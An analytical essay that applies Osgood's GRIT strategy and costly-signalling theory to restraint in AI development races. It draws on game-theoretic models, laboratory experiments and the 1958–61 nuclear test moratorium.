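The generous player has to guard against both, so it can forgive at most one escalation in three. This is enough to end feuds quickly. An accidental escalation leads to two further retaliations on average, and if each side makes one such mistake in a hundred rounds, both still average about 2.97 points per round.

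Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe an earlier computer experiment that arrived at nearly the same rate. In it, 99 random strategies competed with one that was almost tit-for-tat, and the more successful strategies spread. At first, strategies that nearly always escalated took over. Then the near-tit-for-tat strategy displaced them, and much later a strategy that forgave about a third of escalations replaced it. This order matters for an initiator, because generosity succeeded only after stricter strategies had removed most of the exploiters. For a simpler population with three strategies, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that generosity can win outright if it stays below a limit.

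The limit of one third assumes that the game goes on indefinitely. If another round happens only with probability *w*, the game may end before the rival is punished, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3*w*). A player can then safely forgive about a quarter of escalations when *w* is 0.9, a sixth when *w* is 0.8, and none when *w* is two thirds. Below two thirds, even strict tit-for-tat no longer deters a selfish rival, according to a theorem restated in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod 2000).

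Permanent retaliation still deters a selfish rival down to a *w* of one half, but it did badly in Axelrod's second computer tournament. It came 52nd out of 62 entries, the worst result of the 39 that never escalated first. Other programs would escalate once to test its response, and it would then retaliate for the rest of the game. Axelrod points out that the strategy could not announce its threat beforehand. An initiator using GRIT can, which removes part of the problem, but a warning does not prevent accidents.

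Under *contrite tit-for-tat*, a player who escalates by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. If A escalates by mistake, B retaliates in the next round while A cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Each gets 5 points in one of the two rounds and 0 in the other, only 1 point less in total than under steady cooperation. Similarly, an AI firm that launched early because of an internal error could admit it and let its rival launch early once without responding.

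Contrition fails when B wrongly thinks that A escalated, because A doesn't know it has anything to be sorry for and sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Generosity still works, because it doesn't require anyone to know who made the error. Which strategy does better also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, and that contrition had the advantage among players who had.

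Tit-for-two-tats, which overlooks a single escalation, is a simpler way to be lenient. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes it as more robust to error than tit-for-tat. It is less resistant to exploitation than the paper suggests, because a rival that works out the rule can escalate every other round without triggering retaliation. The rival then averages 4 points a round, while the lenient player averages 1.5. Forgiving at random avoids this, because the rival can't tell which escalations will go unpunished.

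People seem to become more lenient when they know that moves can go wrong. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and in most of the games a computer reversed one move in eight. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, players still cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Players who let a first defection pass did well in these games, but when the gains from cooperation were small, with the partner receiving only 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up, players who always defected earned the most.

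Osgood's advice to spread initiatives over many fields may call for even more leniency. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) indicates that reciprocity is harder when players are in several games at once and behaviour in one affects another. For example, a government angry about a trade dispute may not reciprocate an arms initiative it would otherwise have welcomed.

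### Answering a move that is hard to see

The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke studied *tacit bargaining*, in which states try to influence each other's arms policies through actions instead of talks. Tacit bargaining depends heavily on how well each side can see what the other has done.

In the advertising auction, suppose one retailer's agent lowers its bids. The competitor's bids then fall in 80% of hours if it is reciprocating, and in 40% even if it is not, because its budget runs low. If the retailer initially put the chance that the competitor was reciprocating at 25%, one fall should raise that estimate to 40%, and three in a row should raise it to about 73%. The 73% figure is too high if a single budget shortage could have caused all three falls. The retailer would learn more from one fall on the first day of the month, when budgets are full, than from several in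 the last week.

Since single observations are so unreliable, the initiator can respond to an average. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) models players who compare a partner's latest behaviour with its average over several recent periods. Their response is roughly proportional to small changes but levels off for larger ones, so one extreme reading can't set off an extreme reaction. The simulated players returned to cooperation after a lapse in 88% of the settings tested. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because these players were built to reciprocate, unlike a rival looking for weaknesses.

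Such a rival can exploit averaging. If the initiator tolerates any reading within 10% of what it expects, the rival can fall short by 9% every time. To deter this, the initiator has to retaliate for a while whenever the readings get bad enough, though it knows that bad luck will sometimes be the cause. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, cited by Fudenberg and colleagues, showed in 1984 that strategies with this kind of trigger can leave players better off than they would be without cooperation, but the players still lose something to punishments that nobody deserved. The initiator can usually reduce its losses by choosing a concession whose answer is easy to see, if there is one.

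### When a small step can lose everything

Small steps protect the initiator only if it loses little by taking them. When the winner takes the whole prize, a small step can lose all of it. Suppose a developer is a little over two weeks ahead in a race for a contract worth 100, which goes entirely to whoever finishes first. It can halt for up to two weeks and still win, but a third week would lose it the whole 100. If the rival's answer would bring a gain of 6, the developer would have to be about 94% sure of that answer before halting for the third week. The gains of 21 in the earlier example would not come close to covering the loss from a betrayal.

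If nobody knows exactly when the race will end, the risk of halting is spread over time. Each week of halting might then lower the developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, an expected loss of 5% of the contract's value. But the developer will still win either the whole contract or nothing, so the small expected loss should not much reassure a firm that can't survive without the contract.

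A known last round undermines restraint in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it does even more damage when the steps grow, because the largest step comes last. If the initiator announces that it will take steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and then stop, a selfish rival will betray at 8. The relationships in Hua and Watson's model avoid this because the stakes rise to a maximum and stay there, so a good agent always has more to gain by continuing. An initiator can copy that by working towards restraint that both sides renew every month, instead of one large final concession. This won't work if both sides can predict when an outside event, such as one side's development of a decisive technology, will end the game.

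The bound on loss can also fail because being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Suppose developers A and B both start with a capability of 100 on an invented scale. A halts for four weeks and invites B to do the same, but B carries on. In one version of the race, a working developer's capability grows by 5% a week whatever its level. In the other, the growth rate starts at 5% a week but rises in proportion to capability, so a developer at 200 grows by 10% a week.

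| Week | A, steady growth | B, steady growth | B's lead | A, rising growth | B, rising growth | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 122 | 22% | 100 | 123 | 23% |
| 12 | 148 | 180 | 22% | 161 | 227 | 42% |
| 20 | 218 | 265 | 22% | 379 | 955 | 152% |

With steady growth, the halt leaves A at a fixed disadvantage. If A later grew by 6% a week while B stayed at 5%, it would catch up in about 21 weeks. With rising growth, the disadvantage from the same halt keeps increasing after the halt ends. By week 20, B is growing by almost half every week, and A has no realistic way to catch up.

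A is exactly four weeks behind B in both versions, but the value of four weeks differs. The two races look almost the same when the halt ends, with B ahead by 22% in one and 23% in the other, so A can't tell from the result of its halt which race it is in. It has to judge beforehand whether better models speed up the work on their successors, and by how much. The gap will instead shrink without special effort from A if progress gets harder at the frontier or if A can learn from what B publishes.

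None of this matters if B reciprocates, because both then stop at the same level. The danger comes from the time A takes to learn that B hasn't stopped. If A halts for one week at a time and resumes as soon as it sees B still working, B's lead in week 20 is 35% instead of 152% under rising growth, and 5% under steady growth. A 35% lead may still be too much to risk, and the one-week halt limits the damage only if A can tell within the week whether B has stopped. A could also make concessions that don't slow its research, such as sharing its test results or testing software.

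## When a rival believes a concession

A developer that shares its testing software instead of halting its research risks very little, so its rival may wonder whether the gesture means anything. A developer that only wanted its rival to slow down could share the same software just as easily.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a gesture can overcome this kind of suspicion. In his model, a *trustworthy* player would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as in the stag hunt, while an *untrustworthy* player prefers to exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows its own type but not the other's.

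A gesture should raise a rival's trust only as far as a trustworthy developer is more likely to make it than an untrustworthy one. Suppose developer B sees a one-in-three chance that developer A is trustworthy, or odds of 1 to 2. A then publishes a statement of its commitment to safety. If 90% of trustworthy developers would publish one, and 80% of untrustworthy ones, B should multiply the odds by 90/80, which raises its estimate from 33% to only 36%. Suppose instead that A lets B's engineers inspect its training runs, which 60% of trustworthy developers would do but only 10% of untrustworthy ones. B should then multiply the original odds by six, which raises its estimate to 75%.

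Political scientists call an act a *costly signal* if it shows intent because a side with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating it. The inspection nearly qualifies. Most trustworthy developers would happily make the statement, but it isn't a costly signal because a developer with hostile aims could easily make it too.

### Too cheap or too risky

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate, see each other's choices, and then choose again.

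| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy player | Payoff to an untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates alone | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by *α*, so if *α* is 0.2 the first round matters a fifth as much. Each player believes the other is trustworthy with probability *t*.

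An untrustworthy player might cooperate in the first round to look trustworthy. This lowers its payoff by *α* whatever the other player does, because it gets 1 instead of 2 or −1 instead of 0. If the other player is trustworthy and is deceived, the untrustworthy player can exploit it in the second round and get 2. The untrustworthy player therefore gains from the deception if *α* is less than 2*t*.

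A trustworthy player that cooperates first gains *α* + 2 if the other player is also trustworthy, because it does better now and secures cooperation later. It loses *α* if the other player is untrustworthy. When *t* is below one half, it should cooperate first if *α* is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

A first concession therefore convinces if its size lies between these two limits, which are 0.67 and 2 when *t* is one third. A first round worth a tenth of the second would be very safe, but an impostor would gladly give up 0.1 for a one-in-three chance of 2. There is room between the limits because both types lose equally when the other player exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type gives up a chance to exploit. More generally, Kydd's central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy players will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

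In a 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concluded that states which only want security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The formula supports this, since the gap between the limits never closes completely, but it does become very small. When *t* is 0.1, the first concession has to be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 of what follows. Few governments can value a concession that precisely, let alone know how their rival values it, a difficulty critics call the "Goldilocks problem".

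People also respond to signals less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. Trustworthy players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much, so low-stakes signals were indeed less informative. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd expected, but even then only a little over 40% of the time. Where trust began low, such pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

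### Safe steps and convincing steps

Osgood wanted steps small and reversible enough to leave the initiator secure. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) recommend nearly the opposite to states that hope for reciprocation: steps that are difficult to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to show a genuine interest in arms control. Some American officials, for example, dismissed the 1985 Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests as "cheap talk" because the Soviet Union seemed to have finished the tests it needed. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that their three historical cases are too few to generalise from, but Kydd's model leads to a similar conclusion.

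Being able to resume training quickly protects a developer that pauses honestly, but it also makes a pause easier to fake. If a developer halts training but keeps its chips and staff ready, it can resume as soon as it sees its rival carrying on. A developer that never meant to stop for long can resume just as quickly, so it loses almost nothing by pretending. Selling the chips would be far more convincing, but would leave an honest developer unable to resume quickly if its rival did not respond.

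A concession's size doesn't determine whether it can be reversed, however. A developer that publishes its testing methods takes a small but irreversible step, while halting all research for a week is a large step that it can reverse. Neither step is much evidence of good faith unless an untrustworthy developer would be reluctant to take it. Osgood's advice to start small still seems better for an opening move, because an initiator that loses too much on its first step can't take a second. He relied on the initiator's persistence to convince the rival.

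Repeated concessions can persuade a rival, but several are little more convincing than one if a single cause explains them all, as with the bidder whose budget ran low. A developer that has decided to pretend will probably pretend every time. Repetition is more convincing if the losses add up. Suppose a developer gives up 2 units of value with each concession and cannot recover them, and a pretender hopes to gain 9 in the end. A pretender that expects to need five concessions would lose 10, so it has no reason to start. An honest developer would also lose 10, and should make the concessions only if mutual restraint is worth more than that.

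Varied concessions are easier to believe because together they rule out innocent or cynical explanations. A developer might pause training because its new chips were late, but late chips wouldn't explain why it also published its safety tests and invited a rival's engineers to visit. Bidgood and Revill similarly advise states to try several ways of building trust at once.

A concession is even more convincing if it would weaken an exploiter much more than an honest side. A state with no plans to invade anyone loses little by giving up its equipment for crossing rivers, but an aggressor might need it. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states rarely get such an opportunity. They can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. Where defence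 has the advantage, even aggressors have reason to arm defensively, so a peaceful state must make a large concession to stand out. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are often hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software can help either to repair it or to attack it.

Inspection may be more promising because a cheat risks the whole benefit of cheating, while an honest side gives up only some secrecy. Bidgood and Revill describe "demonstrative verification", in which the conceding side supplies the evidence itself, as the United States did when it invited a health minister from Moscow to a converted biological weapons site. They advise the initiator to show publicly that it has kept its word, even if the rival neither reciprocates nor believes it. They also suggest briefing the rival privately before the public announcement that Osgood called for, so that the rival is less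 likely to dismiss the step as propaganda. But a visitor who confirms that work has stopped at one laboratory cannot rule out the existence of another.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A signal has to require a greater sacrifice when there is more to gain by deceiving the rival, and with powerful AI the gain might be enormous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the fear that the United States will use AI to win a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against every other country. They doubt that this is technically possible, but a government that thought otherwise might start a war to prevent it. They therefore ask how the United States could convince such a government that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. This kind of restraint concerns how a country uses AI's power, so a country could practise it while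 developing AI as fast as it liked.

They sort costly signals into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A research programme to make AI models follow that principle |
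| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Researchers' salaries in every later year of the programme |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | AI chips placed in a country that can seize them |

In the model, each side loses *c* in a preventive war. If there is no war, the United States gets its advantage. An aggressive American government would then gain *V* by using it against the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Suppose *c* is 10 and *V* is 50.

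Sunk costs fail as a signal here. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because peace also gives it the chance to win 50. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. This is the reverse of Kydd's condition, in which the trustworthy player will risk more. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The research programme has the further weakness that governments and developers want models that follow instructions anyway.

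Tied hands can work because a government is penalized only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government will keep its promise. The rival still doesn't know which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to, because the promise has changed the government's incentives.

It is hard to see what penalty for breaking a promise could outweigh world dominance. Patell and Guest point out that American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and that other states would have little power to punish a country that dominated them. They suggest that the government could write respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and make the process for changing them public. Congress could also require the president to consult it before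 a first strike. These measures would make breaking a promise more awkward, but probably wouldn't deter a country that stood to dominate the world.

Reducible costs put something more tangible at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This improves on an ordinary deposit with a third party, which the United States could wait to get back before attacking. The penalty still has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, and a loss that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. A country strong enough to threaten its rival's survival might also retake the chips by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike two targets at once.

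### Taking the option away

A *foreclosure guarantee* goes further than a penalty by making exploitation very difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, such as designing new weapons, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. It might also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. A missile that disables itself inside a rival's airspace would be easier to build, because it would need to determine only its location, not who started the war.

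A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would not need to trust American intentions, but it has good reasons to doubt it. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. The rival would have to verify the limits on every system it knew about. It would also have to rule out secret systems, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a model that obeyed its limits could make a scientific discovery that others turned into a weapon.

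A restricted AI system could also help build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to help build only successors that carry the same guarantee. But this would mean designing AI systems to resist changes to their goals, and many safety researchers want to be able to correct those goals if something goes wrong. This is a severe case of the conflict between safety and credibility. A rival would find a permanent restriction the most convincing, but nobody could repair it if it turned out to be a mistake.

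### After the balance of power changes

Even a country that is sincere today faces two difficulties in proving how it will behave later. The first is the *power-shift problem*. A country's restraint now is weak evidence of how it will act after a large shift in power. A government may respect its neighbours because they could retaliate, and stop once they can't. Penalties that would deter it now may also become too small to do so.

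The *type-shift problem* is that intentions change. Voters may elect a more aggressive government, or the same officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. If the rival would lose 10 in a preventive war and 100 if the United States used its advantage, it should hold back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is 10% or less. They apply this reasoning to tied hands too, but a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would work whenever that government took office. The problem seems most serious for signals that only reveal what the present government wants, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint.

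They reply to both difficulties that a rival needs only enough confidence to avoid extreme action, not complete reassurance, and that it probably has several doubts about the threat already. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The overall risk is 15%, above the 10% threshold. If signals of restraint lower the last probability to 30%, the risk falls to 9%, and war is no longer worthwhile. The reassurance may not have to be permanent either, since the rival may expect to catch up.

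A signal could backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are on the way. In the same calculation, if the rules persuaded the rival that the United States had an 80% chance of getting the advantage instead of 60%, the risk would go back up to 12%.

GRIT requires a rival not only to refrain from attacking but also to make a concession of its own, which exposes it to a loss. With the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's version of Kydd's model, a trustworthy player cooperates in the final round only if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be trustworthy. A government could therefore trust its rival enough not to start a war but still be much too suspicious to slow down its own AI programme.

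## Laboratory tests with human players

Kydd modeled how much a suspicious player should trust a concession. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how people respond to concessions, usually in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a scripted opponent. The script plays the initiator, and the subject plays the rival, who can reciprocate its concessions or exploit them. These experiments can show whether people respond to GRIT, but not whether anyone could keep following its rules while a rival took advantage.

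### Conciliation in a simulated arms race

In 1968, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal in a simulated arms race. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984), Pilisuk reported further experiments with this kind of game, a prisoner's dilemma with extra options. In some versions, a player could ask to inspect the other side's weapons before the decisive move, and the other side could refuse. In others, a player could launch a surprise attack.

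When pairs of real players had these options, some players used the inspections to deceive, and some attacked first out of fear, even when an attack had virtually no chance of succeeding. This is a problem for GRIT because a frightened rival may strike before the initiator has made enough concessions to reassure it.

Pilisuk then repeated two conditions with a scripted opponent. One script matched the subject's moves, as in tit-for-tat, and the other was conciliatory. Both were markedly effective at moving subjects towards mutual disarmament, but tit-for-tat exposes the initiator to less exploitation.

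### GRIT compared with tit-for-tat

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold ran a series of experiments in which GRIT did better than tit-for-tat. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 individuals and 32 groups play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four scripts:

- The **GRIT** script made a general statement of its intentions, announced specific moves, and sometimes retaliated when the subject exploited it.
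- The **competitive** script also announced its moves, but used the announcements to deceive.
- The **tit-for-tat** script copied the subject's moves and sent no messages.
- The **control** script cooperated half the time.

GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other three strategies. It worked as well on groups as on individuals, although earlier research had found groups less conciliatory. This is mildly encouraging for using GRIT in rivalries between companies or governments, which also make decisions in groups.

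The competitive script did poorly, which suggests that announcements don't help unless the initiator keeps its word. The comparison with tit-for-tat is harder to interpret. The GRIT script both sent messages and kept cooperating in rounds where tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and either difference could explain the result.

*Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) separated the effects of strategy and communication. Eighty people played a game with six options instead of two, against a script that used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without messages. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with messages drew the most of any combination. Announcing a step therefore seems to add to the effect of taking it, as Osgood thought. The messages also made subjects less likely to deceive the GRIT script.

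However, subjects took advantage of GRIT more often than of tit-for-tat, so a rival's greater cooperation may not leave the initiator better off. Suppose, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that a tit-for-tat player and its rival each independently cooperate half the time. The tit-for-tat player averages 2.25 points a round. If a GRIT player cooperates 90% of the time and this raises its rival's cooperation to 60%, the GRIT player averages only 1.96. It would have to raise the rival's cooperation to about 69% to do as well as the tit-for-tat player.

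Betz suggested that more communication might reduce the exploitation. In a later experiment with 120 people, combining GRIT with tit-for-tat had no advantage over GRIT alone.

### Competitive players

Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes point out in *Influence Strategies*, a review of research on reciprocity, that tit-for-tat offers nothing to a person who is already escalating.

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, tested three strategies in a relationship that had started badly. They classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors, then had them play ten rounds against a script that cooperated only half the time. For the next ten rounds, the script switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT but not to the other two strategies. Constant cooperation may have failed because subjects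 could exploit it without retaliation.

Surprisingly, GRIT worked on competitive people. Pruitt and colleagues define a competitive person as one who tries to do better than the other side, and they cite an experiment by Kuhlman and Marshello in which tit-for-tat failed with such people. Mutual restraint leaves the gap between the two scores at zero, while exploiting a cooperative opponent gives a lead of 5, so no concession should persuade someone who cares only about that gap to hold back.

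Many of the competitors in the 1983 experiment may have been suspicious instead. After the game they rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. If they had escalated because they expected the other player to cheat, an opponent that repeatedly kept its word could have changed their minds. The ratings are only weak evidence of suspicion, since the competitors may have been excusing how they had just played. But if suspicion was the reason, the experiment supports using GRIT with a frightened rival and gives much less evidence about how it would work with an aggressor.

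Kuhlman and Marshello also found that people with a cooperative outlook responded better to constant cooperation than to tit-for-tat. Pruitt and colleagues suggest that tit-for-tat is too harsh a response when such a person fails to cooperate once. GRIT worked with both types in the 1983 experiment, which is useful because an initiator usually doesn't know which type it faces.

### Firmness and forgiveness

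Osgood wanted the initiator to retaliate just enough to cancel the rival's gain. Pruitt and colleagues report that in Lindskold's 1976 research the most effective punishment matched the offence exactly. In one experiment, an opponent responded to a subject's penalty and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects cooperated more with the first promises if the earlier retaliation had equalled their own penalty than if it had been a fixed five or 20 points. But an opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. The experiment therefore supports proportionate over disproportionate retaliation, but it does not show that retaliating works better than not retaliating.

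The advantage of equal retaliation also faded as the promises continued, probably because the opponent no longer retaliated when subjects exploited it. Its earlier retaliation seems to have deterred them much less than continued retaliation would have.

Firmness can also affect people who only observe it. Pruitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched their future opponent bargain with someone else. They later conceded more to an opponent who had reciprocated concessions than to one who had conceded quickly or hardly at all. They saw the reciprocator as stronger than the soft negotiator and fairer than the tough one. An AI company's response to one rival might similarly influence how others treat it.

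The evidence on forgiveness fits GRIT less well. In another experiment from the review, Bixenstine and Gaebelein tested a script that was slow both to retaliate and to forgive. It retaliated 60% of the time after the subject's first refusal to cooperate, 80% after the second and 100% after the third, and it resumed cooperation at the same gradual rate. Subjects cooperated more with this script than with immediate tit-for-tat. A script that was slow to retaliate but quick to forgive did badly, because subjects could exploit it for a while, cooperate once to placate it, and start again. An initiator that follows Osgood and leaves its invitation open after an offence could be exploited in the same way. It could reduce the risk by accepting the rival's apology at once but waiting for several good moves before restoring the full concession.

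Other results favour generosity at the start. Komorita and Mechling found that tit-for-tat worked better if the player had first cooperated unconditionally for a while, and that a longer period helped more, up to the ten rounds they tested. Pruitt and colleagues conclude from several studies that rewarding cooperation every time matters more than punishing every refusal. Both findings support Osgood's advice to persist when the rival does not respond at first, although neither tested GRIT itself.

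### Does the cooperation last?

Lindskold's experiments usually ended with ten rounds in which every script cooperated unconditionally. In the 1978 study, GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of these rounds. GRIT's effect may have worn off, or subjects who had faced the other scripts may have caught up once their opponents became cooperative too.

The advantage lasted longer in another experiment, in which 96 people chose before, after or at the same time as the script. GRIT drew more cooperation than a control script in all three conditions, even when subjects chose after the script and could exploit a concession they had already seen. The difference persisted into the last ten rounds, after the script had stopped retaliating.

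Even this is a limited test of whether cooperation lasts, because the script remained perfectly cooperative. A real initiator might miss a deadline or change leaders, and its rival might then return to escalation. Cooperation also may not spread to other matters. Pruitt and colleagues say research on learning indicates that people often tie a rewarded response to one setting, one kind of behaviour and one person. They recommend varying all three, which gives some indirect support to Osgood's advice to make initiatives in many fields.

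### Building trust in increments

GRIT also assumes that concessions work better if they grow. Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, tested this with an investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another and relies on that person to return some of it. They compared four versions:

| Version | What the first player could do |
|---|---|
| Incremental | Make a series of small but increasing investments |
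| Decreasing | Make a series of investments, each smaller than the last |
| Unrestricted | Make a series of investments of any size |
| One-shot | Invest only once |

The comparison between the first two versions matters most for GRIT. Both allow repeated investments, so if increasing trust helps, the incremental version should clearly do better. The results were mixed. Repeated investment generally led to more cooperation than a single investment, and players seemed to prefer building trust gradually when they had the choice. But much of the benefit of a graduated series may come from repetition rather than from the gradual increase in trust.

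Small commitments might also help larger groups. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) studied games in which players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, so each is tempted to let the others pay. They reasoned that people are willing to contribute if they believe others are contributing at similar levels. Adding a little at a time lets a player avoid contributing much more than the rest.

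*Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* notes that tit-for-tat and raise-the-stakes often achieve high cooperation between two players but have not worked as well in larger groups. A player who withdraws a contribution in a pair hurts only the person who failed to reciprocate, but in a group the withdrawal also hurts everyone who did contribute, and they may withdraw in turn. If five AI companies extend their safety tests and a sixth does not, the five can't punish the sixth by shortening their own tests without also penalising one another.

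### How much carries over to real rivalries

A human initiator may panic after a betrayal or worry that another concession is too risky, but a scripted one has nothing to lose. When both players were human, as in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, even pairs of trustworthy players often failed to cooperate.

Larger losses may make restraint even harder. Korkus (2023), in *Rational and Cooperative Strategies in an Arms Race*, had 52 people, mostly economics and finance students, play a game between two nuclear superpowers and paid them according to their results. Each turn, both players divided their income between weapons and investment. A player whose arsenal got more than 12 units ahead immediately won 70, and the other got nothing. Both began with an income of 20. Since the rival could spend all 20 on weapons, a player had to spend at least 8 on them to be safe in the first turn.

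In the version with eight turns and a 15% return on investment, two players who bought no weapons would each have finished with about 61, and two who bought only enough to be safe would have finished with about 34. Across all versions, players spent an average of 5.25 more units a turn on weapons than defence required, and one side defeated the other in 15 of the 26 games. Players who could talk to each other cooperated more, which fits Betz's finding about messages.

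The overspending suggests that players often had room for a safe first concession, since they could have cut their weapons to the defensive level without risking defeat that turn. Even a small cut below that level could have lost them the game. In Lindskold's prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, a subject who exploited the script gained a few points and the game continued, so GRIT's success there is weak evidence of how it would work in a race that one side can win outright.

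Concessions were also much easier to see in the laboratory. Subjects learned what their opponent had chosen and could respond in the next round. Pruitt and colleagues warn that reciprocity works poorly when an event has no definite time or place, and that people may not notice when someone merely refrains from punishing them. Much restraint in AI would consist of not doing something, such as not launching a model that outsiders didn't know was ready. Osgood's announcements would help the rival notice such restraint, but the rival would still have to find out whether the announcement was true.

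Finally, no player in these games had to justify a failed concession to an employer or to voters. A manager who concedes on a company's behalf may be more cautious than someone playing for points, because the board could object, or more generous, because the money belongs to someone else. The groups in Lindskold and Collins's experiment most resembled an organisation, since their members had to choose moves together.

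## What happened when states tried it

Governments have tried unilateral restraint with real weapons, and their leaders had to defend it to generals, legislators and allies. The results are hard to judge because a rival that makes a concession soon after receiving one may have planned it anyway. The most convincing evidence would be records showing that officials changed their plans in response to the other side's concession, but historians seldom have them.

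### The test moratorium of 1958–61

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and fear of radioactive fallout spread around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests unilaterally. It gave up little, since it remained free to resume and did so that autumn.

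The announcement put the American government under great political pressure. President Eisenhower had seen the appeal of a moratorium as early as 1954, when he told his advisers that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot". Before offering to stop testing, he agreed with Khrushchev to have scientists study whether anyone could detect a secret test. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

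The Soviet step therefore probably helped cause the American one, and it worked through public opinion, as Osgood would later predict. But Eisenhower responded only after experts told him he could catch most cheating.

All three countries hurried through more tests before the talks opened on 31 October. Time's *The Atom: Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations had said his country would keep testing until it reached rough parity with the other two for the year. Osgood advised announcing a date, but doing so also lets each side know how long it has left to get ahead.

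The halt hindered American research on compact weapons. Eisenhower still extended it by two months in 1959, over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Time. The talks stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but for a long time the Soviets wanted what amounted to a veto over the visits. The two sides had narrowed their differences by the spring of 1960, but then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

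The U.S. Department of State's *58. Editorial Note* records that the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, that it would resume nuclear testing. It broke the moratorium two days later, so it must have been preparing to test while the moratorium was still in force. The United States tested underground within about two weeks, but not in the atmosphere until the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

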